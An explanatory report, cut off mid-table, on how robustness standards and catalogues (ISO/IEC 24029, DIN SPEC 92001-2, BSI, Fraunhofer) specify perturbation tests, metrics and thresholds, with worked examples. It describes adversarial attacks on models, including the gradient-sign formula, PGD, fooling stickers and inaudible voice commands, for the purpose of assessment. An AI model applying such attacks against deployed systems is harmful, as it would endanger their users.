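# Perturbation testing requirements in AI robustness standards and assessment catalogues

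## What a perturbation test is and what kinds of document ask for one

Perturbation testing examines how an AI model responds to inputs that differ from the clean data its developers normally score it on. A tester makes controlled changes to the inputs, called perturbations, such as adding noise to photographs or spelling mistakes to sentences, and measures how the model's output or performance changes. The test assesses robustness, which the technical report TR 24029-1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) defines as the "ability of an AI system to maintain its level of performance under any ...". ISO and IEC are two international standards bodies that write AI standards through a joint committee.

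Taken literally, that definition is untestable, since nobody can try every circumstance. ISO/IEC acknowledge that the inputs in a test are unlikely to vary enough to guarantee anything about a system's performance. A practical test replaces "any circumstances" with a finite list of them. ISO and IEC, the German standards body DIN, the German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the research organisation Fraunhofer and the standards committees for road vehicles have all published documents that call for perturbation tests or something close to them. These documents mostly describe how to draw up the list, and leave much of its content to the provider (the organisation that develops or supplies the system) and the assessor (the person or body that judges the system or the provider's evidence).

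### The steps of a test

Suppose a company has trained a model to recognise traffic signs in photographs (the figures here and in the next example are invented). The reference data are 1,000 photographs with known correct answers, and the model gets 95% of them right. The tester picks a perturbation family, or kind of perturbation. Here it is sensor noise, which a program imitates by adding a random amount to the brightness of every pixel. The severity is the strength of the noise. The tester sets three levels, at which the random amounts have standard deviations of 5, 15 and 30 on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. The metric is the share of signs the model names correctly. Before the test, the company sets the threshold at a loss of at most 10 percentage points.

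On the three noisy copies of the data the model scores 93%, 88% and 71%. Subtraction gives the first of the two basic measures:

performance drop = reference score − perturbed score

The drops are 2, 7 and 24 points, so the model passes at the first two levels and fails at the third. Because the noisy photographs are copies of the clean ones, the tester can attribute the drops to the noise. The overall verdict, however, depends on which levels the company tests and how it combines the results. If it averages the drops over all three levels, the model narrowly fails with 11 points. If the scale had stopped at the second level, the same model would have passed comfortably with an average of 4.5 points.

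Text needs different perturbations and often a different measure. ISO/IEC (2025), in the draft standard DIS 24029-3, take an example from CheckList, a method for testing language models that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020: swap random characters with their neighbours and see whether the output changes. Say a model sorts product reviews into positive and negative, and the tester puts one such typing error into each of 500 reviews. A review passes if the model gives the same answer with and without the error. If 40 answers change, then

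failure rate = failed tests ÷ all tests = 40 ÷ 500 = 8%

and with a threshold of 5% the model fails. The tester needs no correct answers for this, only the model's own two outputs, which makes such tests cheap to run on large amounts of raw text. What the tester does need is a statement of the behaviour to expect. For a typing error that is "no change". In another of the draft's examples the tester adds a positive phrase to the end of a text, and the model fails if its confidence in a positive verdict falls by more than a set amount.

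The two measures can disagree on the same data. Of the 40 answers that changed, some went from right to wrong (call their number *a*) and the rest from wrong to right (*b*). With 500 reviews and two possible answers,

performance drop = (*a* − *b*) ÷ 500, while failure rate = (*a* + *b*) ÷ 500.

If *a* and *b* are both 20, the performance drop is zero, even though a typo changed the model's answer for about one review in twelve. In a test of this kind, the drop can never exceed the failure rate, but it can be zero when the failure rate is not. A company that wants to know how many customers will see erratic answers should therefore look at the failure rate, and use the drop to measure the change in overall accuracy.

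### Accidental changes and deliberate ones

Perturbations can be accidental, such as noise and typing errors, or made deliberately by an attacker. *DIN SPEC 92001-2*, a German specification on AI robustness, distinguishes corruption robustness, which concerns naturally occurring noise and outliers in the data, from adversarial robustness, which concerns attacks that use mathematically optimised perturbations to make the model fail.

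The mechanics differ as well. In a corruption test the tester draws perturbations at random, or from a recorded set of real conditions, and reports how the model does on the whole. In an adversarial test a program searches for the change that does the most damage within a fixed limit. The Fast Gradient Sign Method, one of the attacks that ISO/IEC name in the draft, does this in a single step:

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ *L*(*x*, *y*))

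Here *x* is the original image, *y* its correct label and *L* the model's error on it. The gradient ∇ₓ*L* gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change raises the error. The attack moves every pixel by the same small amount *ε* in that direction. Projected Gradient Descent, also in the draft, takes many smaller steps and brings the image back within the limit after each one. The score is the share of images that the model misclassifies under a given maximum perturbation.

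Severity can therefore represent a real condition in a corruption test, such as visibility in fog, whereas in an adversarial test it is *ε*, the limit on how much the attacker may change the input. An adversarial change too small for a person to notice can cause errors in a model that handles random noise of the same size well. A good adversarial result holds only for the attack used, because a stronger attack may find errors that it missed. A model can do well on one kind of robustness and badly on the other, so the statement that it "is robust to perturbations" is not very informative on its own.

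Both kinds of test cover only inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists the model and its training data as other places where things can go wrong, with or without an attacker. A perturbation test will not reveal how somebody tampered with the training data unless the damage shows up on the inputs tested.

### The decisions behind a verdict

The traffic-sign company made half a dozen choices before it had a result. Every perturbation test needs the same ones.

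| Decision | What it settles | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Families | Which kinds of perturbation to apply: noise, blur, fog, typing errors, attacks | The provider, working from the operating domain (the conditions for which it intends the system); an assessor can ask for more |
| Severities | How strong each perturbation gets, in how many levels and in what unit | The provider |
| Combinations | Which families to apply together, such as rain at night | The provider |
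| Sampling | Which inputs to perturb, how many, and how many random draws for each | The provider's test engineers, or a laboratory that works for the provider or assessor |
| Metric | Performance drop or failure rate; which score; average or worst level | The provider, sometimes with a standard for the task as a guide |
| Threshold | The largest drop or failure rate that still counts as a pass | The provider, before the test; the assessor or the customer judges whether it is strict enough |

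The provider appears in every row because it knows the system and its intended use better than anyone else, but it also has the most to gain from an easy test.

Testers cannot avoid some of these choices, because the number of possible tests grows quickly. Ten families at five severities make 50 single tests. Ten families form 45 pairs, and with 25 combinations of severity for each pair, the number of tests rises to 1,125. For groups of three, it is 15,000. Nobody runs all of these on a large dataset for every version of a model, so testers choose a subset. The ISO/IEC draft calls for tests on "meaningful combinations" of perturbations, which is sensible but gives testers very little guidance on which combinations to choose.

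Sampling can change whether a system passes. A measured failure rate *F* from *n* independent tests has a standard error of about √(*F*(1 − *F*) ÷ *n*). For 40 failures in 500 reviews, this gives a 95% range of roughly 5.6% to 10.4%, which is above the 5% threshold. Eight failures in 100 reviews are also 8%, but the range is about 3% to 13%, so the true rate may well be below the threshold. A threshold is therefore incomplete without a minimum number of tests. The choice of inputs also matters. ISO/IEC point out that robustness results can vary with the test dataset, and that deciding whether a dataset is relevant often depends on human judgement.

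### "Shall", "should" and "can"

How far a document limits the provider's choices depends partly on its verbs. The ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2 (2021), which set the rules for drafting ISO and IEC documents, give each verb a fixed meaning. "Shall" marks a requirement, which must be met to claim conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation, meaning that the committee thinks one course particularly suitable but does not exclude others. "May" gives permission, and "can" states that something is possible. If a document says "the tester can use blur", a test without blur still conforms. Normative text contains the conditions for a claim of conformity. Informative text explains or gives examples, and a provider can ignore it and still claim conformity.

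The same rules allow only requirements that can be objectively verified, and they ban phrases such as "sufficiently strong" as subjective. This is difficult to achieve for robustness. An assessor can easily verify that a provider set a threshold before the test and recorded its reasons, but whether the threshold was a good one is a matter of judgement, even if the requirement is worded with "shall". The Directives do allow documents in which the supplier chooses certain characteristics freely, provided it states its choices, but not for health and safety requirements. The robustness documents from ISO and IEC describe assessment methods and are not product safety standards, so that exclusion does not obviously apply to them. It does show that the Directives treat leaving such values to the supplier as a danger.

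No ISO or IEC document is binding by itself, even where it uses "shall". ISO/IEC explain that an obligation arises when a law or contract refers to the document. The EU AI Act is the law most likely to matter here.

### The types of document

The three parts of the ISO/IEC 24029 series, on the robustness of neural networks, each have a different status. Part 1, TR 24029-1 (March 2021), is a technical report, which ISO publishes to inform rather than to set requirements, so a provider cannot meaningfully claim to conform to it. Its informative annex on data perturbation includes noising, brightening and blurring, according to the table of contents that DIN publishes. Part 2 is a full International Standard (ISO/IEC, 2023) and covers formal methods, which prove mathematically that a property holds over a whole region of inputs, whereas a perturbation test only samples points from that region.

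Part 3 covers statistical methods, so it is the part most relevant to perturbation testing. It is still a draft, dated December 2025, and the vote among ISO/IEC members closed on 28 April 2026. According to a warning on its first page, the content may change without notice and readers may not refer to it as an International Standard. Its many "shalls" therefore show only what the committee intends to require.

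DIN SPEC 92001-2 carries less weight than a national standard, despite its name. DIN published it in December 2020 by the PAS ("publicly available specification") procedure, a fast route for a temporary group of interested organisations. DIN (2024) requires at least three members, lets them adopt the text by simple majority and makes a public draft optional. The members need not represent different interests, as KAN (2024), the German commission for occupational safety in standardisation, also notes in its position on documents of this kind. The group behind this document was much broader than the minimum. DIN's *Robust AI* lists about twenty participants, including Bosch, Microsoft's German company, the testing firm TÜV Süd Auto Service and several universities, with the company neurocat as initiator. DIN's rules limit an edition to six years, so this one must be revised, replaced or withdrawn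 by December 2026.

ISO also uses the term PAS, but with a slightly different meaning. An ISO/PAS is published to meet an urgent market need and, according to ISO, is based on a consensus within an ISO working group or an outside organisation. It too lasts six years at most, and ISO then converts it into an International Standard or withdraws it. ISO/PAS 8800 of 2024, on AI in road vehicles, is one example. The other main automotive document, ISO 21448 of 2022, is a full International Standard. It covers hazards that arise when a function works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation on the road.

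An audit criteria catalogue is a list of points for an auditor to check. BSI's *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* (2021) sets a voluntary baseline for AI services in the cloud. BSI's question-and-answer page on it, *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, describes its limits. BSI neither selects the auditors nor reviews their reports, there is no certification procedure, and the agency has decided not to update the current version while international work continues. The page also describes how far robustness can be audited as an open question. The provider analyses and documents, the auditor reports, and the customer must decide whether the result is good enough for its purpose and bears the remaining risk. BSI's *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* (2025) is a more practical document for banks and insurers, with suggested test methods and tools. BSI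 offers it as support for carrying out the EU AI Act, and it creates no legal duties of its own.

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) is an assessment catalogue from the Fraunhofer institute IAIS. It is written for developers and assessors who have to turn abstract quality goals into criteria for a particular application. The catalogue has no formal standing in the standards system, and a provider follows it by choice or because a customer's contract requires it.

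## State the goal and justify the tests: the ISO/IEC 24029 series

The ISO/IEC 24029 series regulates how a provider chooses its tests but does not prescribe specific tests. The provider states what its system should be robust to, plans tests for that goal, sets a threshold and gives its reasons. The draft of Part 3, which contains the series' rules for statistical tests, does not list perturbations that every neural network must withstand or set a maximum acceptable performance drop.

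### Why ISO/IEC leave the list open

The main argument for this approach is that neural networks have too many uses for one list of tests. ISO/IEC mention realistic perturbations such as power-line noise in heart recordings, changes of lighting and weather in images, accents and background noise in speech, and worn sensors in networks of connected devices. A list covering all of these would consist mostly of tests irrelevant to any given system, while limiting it to tests that suit every system would leave little more than adding noise. ISO/IEC think it impossible to list every way of specifying the conditions, because they largely depend on the use case.

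Severity raises the same problem within a single perturbation family. Turbulent air makes distant objects shimmer, and the damage to the image depends on the viewing geometry, the state of the atmosphere and the wavelength, according to *Atmospheric Turbulence Simulation Module*, part of the documentation for NRTK, a software toolkit for perturbing images. Turbulence can ruin the picture from a camera that watches a coastline several kilometres away but make no visible difference to one that reads a traffic sign at 30 metres, so a severity level that is realistic for the first camera would be unrealistic for the second. NRTK's *Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision* lists the settings that each risk affects, which for camera vibration are ground and sea.

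Developers can also train for the perturbations on a published list. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) describes an experiment in which copies of the same image classifier were each trained on one kind of noise or blur and tested on the other kinds. Training on one kind of noise also helped against other kinds of noise, and the same was true of blur. The experiment found no other overlap of this sort among the 17 perturbations studied. It used a single network design, so the result may not hold for others. If it does, a developer could train a model on the listed families and pass the tests without making the model more robust to anything else.

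The same finding is a problem for lists that providers write themselves, because a pass is weak evidence about any family of perturbations the provider left out. ISO/IEC addresses this by asking providers to justify their choices. Suppose the traffic-sign company tests up to a noise level of 15 and explains that its camera's noise never exceeds 12, even at night. An engineer can check that claim by measuring the camera's noise. If a standard set the level at 15 for everyone, nobody would need to make that check.

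This is a good argument, but it holds only if the reasons are specific enough to check and the assessor has the competence and authority to reject them. It also counts only against a universal list of tests, and doesn't settle whether all traffic-sign readers should face the same ones.

### Part 1: six steps to a decision

Part 1, the technical report of 2021, describes the procedure in its simplest form. ISO/IEC present a typical workflow of six steps:

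1. State the robustness goals, with the metrics that will show whether the system meets them.
2. Plan the tests: the methods, the test environment, the data to collect and the edge cases to include. The result is a written testing protocol.
3. Carry out the tests according to the protocol, in the real world, in simulation or both.
4. Analyse the outcome with the metrics from step 1.
5. Interpret the results.
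6. Decide whether the system has met the objectives. If it has not, go back to whichever earlier step needs repair.

ISO/IEC refer to the clinical investigation plan in ISO 14155, the standard for medical device trials, for the contents of the protocol. In a clinical protocol, researchers commit to a measure of success before they see any results. The workflow has the same safeguard because the team picks its metrics in step 1 and uses them in step 4.

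Step 6 undoes some of this, because the repairs that ISO/IEC suggest include adding goals, changing or adding metrics, and planning the tests again. These changes can be legitimate, since a team may discover that its metric was a bad one. But a company whose sign reader lost 24 points under strong noise could also return to step 2, drop the strongest noise level and pass at the second attempt, all while following the workflow. The protocol covers record-keeping, so a trace of the first attempt should remain, but a technical report cannot require anyone to disclose it.

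ISO/IEC insist that a goal must be precise enough to test. "Robust to inputs dissimilar to those on which it has been trained" is too vague, because the same network can meet this goal or fail it depending on the inputs. In their improved version, ISO/IEC add that the inputs come from the same domain and can be physically possible or hypothetical, and they name a set of metrics that includes the root mean square error and the maximum error. The improved goal still doesn't specify a perturbation family, severity or threshold, so a provider could adopt it word for word and then test with barely visible noise.

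The methods for step 2 fall into three classes. Statistical methods calculate performance on specified datasets, so another team can reproduce the result. Formal methods prove a property over a whole domain. Empirical methods, such as field trials, rely on observation and expert judgement, and another team may not get the same result. Adding noise to 1,000 photographs and counting the errors is a statistical test, while a test drive in real fog is an empirical one. ISO/IEC consider that statistical and empirical methods usually need to be combined. They also point out that no current method measures robustness as a whole, so an evaluator has to judge it from partial indicators.

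For a statistical assessment, the team has to choose the test data, the setting of the model, the metrics and the method for reaching a decision. The setting is easy to overlook. For example, a developer may test a model on a large computer and then install a version that uses less precise numbers on a car's chip, where it may be less robust.

The choice of metric can change the result completely. ISO/IEC warn that some metrics mislead when one class is much larger than another. Take an invented example in which a model inspects 1,000 machine parts, of which 10 are defective. On clear photographs it finds 9 of the 10 defects and raises no false alarms, so its accuracy is 99.9%. On blurred photographs it finds none of them, and its accuracy is still 99.0%. The performance drop is 0.9 points, although the model has become useless. Balanced accuracy, another metric in Part 1, is the average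 of the share correct in each class:

clear: (100% + 90%) ÷ 2 = 95%

blurred: (100% + 0%) ÷ 2 = 50%

The drop is 45 points by this metric. With a threshold of 10 points, whether the model passes depends on which of the two metrics is used.

The decision depends on a contrastive measure, ISO/IEC's term for the drop in performance from a reference dataset to each dataset that represents changed circumstances. ISO/IEC make this comparison separately for each changed dataset, so an average should not hide a bad result under strong noise. They give no threshold value. The drop only has to be "sufficiently low", wording that ISO/IEC's drafting rules would not allow in a requirement. ISO/IEC explain that the evaluation is case-specific because different organisations and situations need different goals.

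The report has the same status in Europe, where the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted the text as their own technical report, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). It is not a harmonised standard under the EU AI Act.

### The perturbations in Annex A

Annex A of Part 1 is the closest the series comes to a list of perturbations. The table of contents, in the version DIN publishes for ISO/IEC, lists nine families under the headings "Example image perturbations" and "Example sound perturbations".

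| Family in Annex A | Usual meaning of the term |
|---|---|
| Homogeneous noising | Random changes to pixel values, equally strong across the whole image |
| Brightening | Higher brightness, as in strong light or overexposure |
| Vibration and rotation | Movement of the camera, which shakes or tilts the image |
| Atmospheric turbulence | Distortion from air of uneven temperature, which bends light irregularly |
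| Blurring | Loss of sharp edges, for example through poor focus |
| Blooming | Electric charge that spills from an overexposed pixel into its neighbours, so that a bright lamp becomes a blob |
| Smear | A streak that a bright light leaves across the image while the sensor is being read |
| Sound attacks in the human-audible range | Sounds that people can hear but may not recognise as a command to the machine |
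| Ultrasound-based attacks | Commands above the range of human hearing that a microphone still picks up |

All seven image families can arise without an attacker, but both sound families are attacks. No heading covers ordinary background noise or a cheap microphone, although ISO/IEC use both as examples in the draft of Part 3. Rain, snow, written text and tables of numbers have no heading either.

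The literature behind the report probably explains this selection. The bibliography of the Russian edition, GOST R's *Информационные технологии (ИТ). Интеллект искусственный. Оценка робастности нейронных сетей* (2022), includes works on camera shake, simulated turbulence, charge-coupled devices (a type of image sensor), and hidden and inaudible voice commands. ISO/IEC apparently drew on camera physics and security research into voice assistants rather than trying to cover every kind of input.

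The annex is useful as a set of examples. An engineer who has considered only noise and blur may learn from it that bright lamps also cause problems. It would make a poor compulsory list, since none of the nine families is relevant to a program that sorts emails. Because the annex is informative, a provider can leave out all nine without contradicting Part 1.

### Part 2: a proof needs a limit

A formal proof covers every input in a region, so the provider has to state exactly where the region ends. In Part 2, ISO/IEC take an image that a network correctly classifies as a car. The property to prove is that the network still answers "car" after any rotation of up to 5 degrees:

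*f*(*R*(*x*, *θ*)) = "car" for every *θ* from −5° to 5°

Here *x* is the image, *R*(*x*, *θ*) is the same image rotated by the angle *θ*, and *f* is the network's answer. A tester who tries −5, −2.5, 0, 2.5 and 5 degrees might miss an error at 3.7 degrees, but a proof covering every angle in the range would rule it out. Without a limit on the angle, the property might not be desirable, because a handwritten 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, and a network that still answered "6" would be wrong.

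The limit is part of the domain, which ISO/IEC define as the set of possible inputs characterised by attributes of the environment. For a system that captures faces, the attributes might be a size of at least 40 by 40 pixels and a face more than 70% visible. ISO/IEC require clearly defined attributes ("shall") and recommend that the robustness specification set bounds on them ("should"). Developers can use these attributes to work out how to generate new inputs from existing ones, so the attributes also determine which perturbations make sense.

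Comparisons of two networks' stability must use the same task, domain and objective. A company with a proof up to 5 degrees therefore cannot rank its network above a competitor's with a proof up to 3 degrees, because the competitor may never have tried 5. ISO/IEC also allow assessors to look for the largest domain in which a network is stable. If the result is 4.2 degrees, a customer can compare it with the angles at which its own cameras are mounted, without relying on the supplier's pass criterion.

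Formal methods have serious drawbacks. The rotation proof holds for only one photograph. A guarantee for all possible inputs is easier to specify when each input has a meaning, as in a system that prevents aircraft collisions, than when the inputs are thousands of single pixels. Proofs also become hard to carry out as networks grow, and some attempts end without a result. The 5-degree limit is only an example, so a provider still has to justify its own.

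### Part 3: what the draft would make binding

The draft of Part 3 turns much of Part 1's advice on statistical tests into requirements. National members of ISO/IEC collected comments on the draft before the vote closed. Greece collected them from 2 February to 27 March 2026.

The wording of the current draft of Part 3 may still change. In the 2022 draft of Part 2, ISO/IEC wrote that, "to be of practical use", a domain "needs to be determined" by clearly defined attributes, then changed this to "shall be determined" in the final standard. A recommendation in the Part 3 draft could similarly become a requirement, or a requirement could become weaker.

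| Matter | Part 1 (2021, informative) | Part 3 (draft of December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and metrics | First step of a typical workflow | "Shall": specify and document both at the start |
| Type, variability and intensity of perturbations | Part of planning, with examples in Annex A | "Should": describe them formally and justify them |
| Single and combined perturbations | One or more changed datasets | "Shall": test singly whenever possible, and in meaningful combinations |
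| Threshold | A "sufficiently low" drop | "Shall": set it before the assessment and justify it |
| Test data | Relevance often a matter of human judgement | "Shall": document and justify the design and origin of the data |
| Attacks | One possible source of test data | "Can": a short clause on measurement |

ISO/IEC require a threshold but only recommend describing the intensity of the perturbation. This is a weakness, because a threshold of 10 points means little unless the reader also knows how strong the noise was.

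Other clauses partly close this gap. The provider must document any program it uses to transform the data, and an assessor could find the noise level in that documentation. However, the required justification concerns the design of the dataset and the constraints of the assessment method. Only the recommendation directly covers whether the noise is as strong as the noise in real use.

The threshold clauses are the firmest in the draft. The provider must set the threshold before the assessment, considering the task, the domain, the use case, existing knowledge and good practice. If the measured drop or failure rate is below it, the system "shall be considered robust" in that respect. This seems to bind the assessor too. If the threshold is documented and the result is below it, the assessor can hardly reach a different verdict without disputing the provider's justification or data.

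A fallback clause makes the rule easier to satisfy. A provider that sets no threshold at the start must set one during design, "considering a baseline performance evaluation". This is sensible for a new task, where nobody yet knows what a good model can achieve. But ISO/IEC do not define the baseline. If it includes perturbed data, the traffic-sign company could learn that its model loses 24 points under strong noise, then set a threshold of 25 and still have set it before the formal assessment.

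A lenient threshold also weakens later monitoring. The provider must collect data from actual use and check the system against the same thresholds, at intervals that depend on the risk. If the company allows a drop of 25 points, its monitoring will not raise an alarm when the sign reader loses 20 points on the road.

The requirement to test perturbations both singly and together clearly improves on Part 1. Single tests show which perturbation causes a drop, but combinations are also necessary because the effects may not add up. Darkness alone might lower a model's score by 4 points and rain alone by 5, while rain at night lowers it by 25. A provider may also divide the domain into parts if it justifies the division and tests each part against its own threshold. This prevents good daytime results from hiding bad ones at night, although the provider can still set a more lenient threshold for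 night if it has a reason.

The provider also decides where the domain ends. ISO/IEC use the example of a speech recogniser for the German spoken in Germany. Background speech, a poor microphone and rare loanwords fall within its domain, so tests with them measure in-domain robustness. Austrian German falls outside it, so tests with Austrian speakers measure out-of-domain robustness. The provider must document which of the two it assesses, but it need not assess both. It can therefore keep a difficult condition out of the main test by declaring it outside the domain. This may be honest, since a road sign reader for daytime use need not work at night, but drivers then have to know about the restriction.

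### Five ways to measure robustness

The draft describes five families of measures and what each is good for, but it does not specify which one the provider should use.

Performance drops are the contrastive measure from Part 1 with an added threshold, which the provider must set in advance. ISO/IEC consider them especially useful for out-of-domain tests. Targeted assessment counts failures under a perturbation that the tester understands well enough to model, such as typing errors. It suits in-domain tests and gives a failure rate, but the draft sets no minimum number of tests for calculating that rate.

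Separability metrics turn the question round and estimate the smallest change that would alter the network's decision. Suppose the network gives "stop sign" a score that is 0.6 higher than the score of the next-best answer. If a change of one unit in the input can reduce this lead by at most 3, then

smallest harmful change ≥ 0.6 ÷ 3 = 0.2

The figure of 3 is the local Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the lead can change near this input. Calculating it exactly is usually infeasible for a large network, so the method ISO/IEC cite estimates it from samples using extreme value theory, the statistics of very large and very small values. If the estimate is too low, the network looks safer than it is. ISO/IEC recommend these metrics for comparing models but advise against using them alone as an absolute assessment.

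Statistical reliability engineering estimates the probability that a network violates a robustness property. The provider sets a critical probability beforehand, and the network passes if the estimate is lower. This is hard when failures are rare. With a probability of one in a million, a tester would need about a million random perturbations to see a single failure on average. A technique called multi-level splitting divides the way to failure into stages that are each fairly likely:

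*P*(failure) = *P*(stage 1) × *P*(stage 2 | stage 1) × … × *P*(failure | last stage)

Six stages with a probability of 0.1 each give an overall probability of one in a million, and a few thousand samples per stage may be enough to estimate the stage probabilities. The result still depends on how the tester draws the perturbations, because a failure that is rare among small random changes may be common in fog.

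ISO/IEC include two measures of uncertainty in the same family. One is Shannon entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where the *p* are the probabilities that the network assigns to the possible answers. It is low when the network is confident. The other is Monte Carlo dropout, in which the tester switches off random parts of the network, repeats the calculation and looks at how much the answers vary. According to ISO/IEC, low entropy suggests greater robustness. This is doubtful as a general rule, because a network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign with 99% confidence also has low entropy.

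Curvature analysis, the last of the five, examines the geometry of the network's outputs. It assumes that real data lie close to a fairly simple surface within the huge space of possible inputs. If this is true, a robust network's outputs should also form a simple surface with little curvature. ISO/IEC again recommend the method for comparing networks rather than for judging one alone.

In practice, a provider that needs a pass-or-fail result has to use performance drops, targeted tests or failure probabilities. The performance drop and the failure rate can give conflicting results on the same data, so the provider can choose whichever makes its system look better, as long as the measure suits the task and the provider documents it.

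### Data and attacks

The data affect how firmly a tester can attribute a drop in performance to a perturbation. ISO/IEC distinguish three types of dataset, which the following examples illustrate using fog.

A common dataset is a single collection of inputs that represent a given domain. The tester might take 1,000 ordinary street photographs and add artificial fog with a program. Any drop in performance then comes from the added fog, which may not look much like real fog.

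Instance-level contrastive data consist of pairs that should differ only in the condition under test. For example, a fixed camera could photograph the same parked cars on a clear morning and on a foggy one. Such pairs show real fog and allow a fair comparison, but they are expensive to collect in large numbers.

Set-level contrastive data consist of two datasets, which can differ in size and source. A tester might compare 5,000 clear photographs from Munich with 800 foggy ones from Hamburg. ISO/IEC require that fog be the main difference between them. This can be hard to show, since the cities may also differ in their streets, cars and cameras. If the model does worse on the Hamburg photographs, fog may be only part of the cause. The effect of fog may also be hidden if those photographs show simpler scenes.

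The normal data in both contrastive types must be representative of the intended domain, and the provider must document how it selected, generated or transformed the data. These requirements give an assessor much more to examine than Part 1 does, and they are probably the most practical improvement in the draft. For example, an assessor who knows where the foggy photographs came from can ask for better ones.

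The clause on adversarial robustness is only two sentences long. It gives the misclassification rate as a possible measure, and the Fast Gradient Sign Method and Projected Gradient Descent as possible attacks. It also mentions mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, which is not normally a way of attacking one. The clause contains no "shall" or "should" and sets no maximum perturbation size or minimum attack strength.

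A provider can therefore run the single-step method, report a low error rate and skip the multi-step method that might have found many more errors. Under the general requirements, a provider that identifies attacks as a new risk during design must still set a threshold for them. But it also chooses which attack the system has to withstand, and even a strict threshold is easy to meet if the attack is weak.

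### What an assessor could object to

The traffic-sign model from the opening example passed at noise levels of 5 and 15 and failed at 30. Under Part 1, the company could leave out the third level. The draft of Part 3 would make this harder because the company would have to document the domain and the risks to robustness, cover as much of the domain as possible, and describe the program that adds the noise.

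If the test noise stops at 15, an assessor can ask how noisy the cameras are in use. If measurements show levels of 25 on winter evenings, and the company sells the system for use then, the test does not cover the domain as required. If nobody has measured the cameras, the objection is much weaker, because ISO/IEC only recommend justifying the intensity and the draft contains no figure to compare with the company's 15. The company could probably keep the easy test and still claim conformity.

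## Start from threats and risks: DIN SPEC 92001-2 and the BSI catalogues

Unlike ISO/IEC, DIN and BSI want a provider to start by working out what could go wrong with its system and how much harm that would do, and then to base its robustness work on the answer. The traffic-sign company would first have to measure how often strong noise occurs in its camera images.

### Why risk should decide what to test

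Since testers cannot run every test, they need a rule for what to leave out. Expected harm is the obvious candidate. For a single condition, such as fog,

expected harm per input = *p* × *F* × *h*

where *p* is the share of inputs that the condition affects, *F* is the failure rate under that condition and *h* is the harm that one failure does. A perturbation test only gives an estimate of *F*. The provider has to get *p* from weather records or field measurements, and *h* from an analysis of what happens after an error.

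The formula also yields a threshold. If *H* is the largest expected harm that the provider will accept from one condition, the model passes when

*F* ≤ *H* ÷ (*p* × *h*)

Suppose the traffic-sign company counts each misread sign as one unit of harm and accepts one misread sign per 1,000 from any single cause. With invented figures for how often each condition occurs, the thresholds are:

| Condition | Share of signs affected | Highest acceptable failure rate |
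|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise at night | 20% | 0.5% |
| Low sun | 4% | 2.5% |
| Dense fog | 1% | 10% |

A uniform threshold of 10% would suit fog but be twenty times too lenient for noise. The acceptable failure rate also depends on how harmful an error is. In dense fog, the driver may not see the sign either, and so cannot correct the machine's error. If that makes an error ten times as harmful, the acceptable failure rate in fog falls from 10% to 1%.

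The best argument for starting from risk is that the threshold then follows from a few numbers, each of which an assessor can dispute separately. ISO/IEC instead ask the provider to justify its threshold. Even when starting from risk, someone still has to choose *H*, and that choice can't be settled by measurement.

*Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness assessment under the EU AI Act, points out that the intended use determines which input changes are critical, and that Article 9 of the Act already requires providers to identify, estimate and evaluate foreseeable risks. A provider that has done this analysis can use it to choose perturbations with little extra work.

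*AI Hazard Management* (2023) gives a short example of this approach. The developers consider attacks extremely unlikely, because creating manipulated data and getting them into the system would take enormous effort. Noisy measurements are realistic in operation, so the developers concentrate on noise. They choose a metric and an acceptance criterion, then measure the model's performance on perturbed inputs. If the result is not tolerable, they retrain the model on an enlarged training set and measure again. They also have to monitor overall performance, which can fall as robustness rises.

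The provider has to choose its tests before it knows *F*, but it can still rule out some conditions without testing them. Since *F* cannot exceed 1, the expected harm cannot exceed *p* × *h*, so the provider can skip a condition if *p* × *h* is below *H*. A type of damage that affects one sign in 5,000 would qualify. But ten such conditions together affect up to one sign in 500, which is twice the limit for a single cause, and roads have many more than ten rare conditions. The provider would therefore also need a limit on the total expected harm.

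Severity needs the same treatment, because mild noise is usually more common than strong noise. Suppose model A loses 2, 8 and 20 points at three noise levels, while model B loses 10 points at each. Both have an average drop of 10 points. If 90% of noisy photographs are at the lowest level, 9% at the middle one and 1% at the highest, the expected drops are very different:

A: 0.90 × 2 + 0.09 × 8 + 0.01 × 20 = 2.72 points

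B: 10 points

*A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021) criticises common summary scores for hiding how fast performance falls as severity rises. It also lists the role of likelihood and downstream consequences among the open questions. Researchers had therefore not agreed on how to do this kind of calculation when DIN published its specification in 2020.

### Attackers upset the calculation

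An attacker, unlike the weather, looks for a model's weaknesses. Suppose one sign in ten million carries a sticker designed to fool the sign reader. By the rule above, the company could skip the test, since *p* × *h* is only 0.0000001. But the figure may be that low because nobody has yet found a sticker that works. Once somebody has, other people can print a thousand copies and put them where a misread sign does the most damage, so *p* and *h* both rise. The likelihood of an attack therefore depends partly on the model's failure rate, which the company won't know if it skips the test.

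This weakens the reasoning in *AI Hazard Management*. An attack that takes enormous effort today may take very little after someone publishes a tool for it. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) also sets attacks aside, for a track detector on a driverless train, but it requires the developers to write down why the system does not need adversarial robustness and a team with expertise in safety, AI and the domain to approve the argument. Approval by colleagues is weaker than approval by an outsider, but an assessor who disagrees can challenge the written argument.

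For deliberate changes, a provider needs a threat model, not just a frequency. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines a threat model as the assumptions about what an attacker can know and do. A provider can argue about access and cost even without a record of past attacks. For example, if an attacker can reach the camera's view but not its software, stickers matter more than manipulated image files.

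### DIN SPEC 92001-2: five steps, taken twice

DIN SPEC 92001-2 (DIN, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2020) treats adversarial robustness and corruption robustness separately. After a general clause on risk management, it has one clause for each kind, and both clauses contain the same five steps. The starting pages in the table of contents show roughly how much space DIN gives to each step.

| Step | Adversarial robustness | Corruption robustness |
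|---|---|---|
| Scope, context and criteria | Less than a page | Less than a page |
| Threat model analysis | About 2 pages | About 2 pages |
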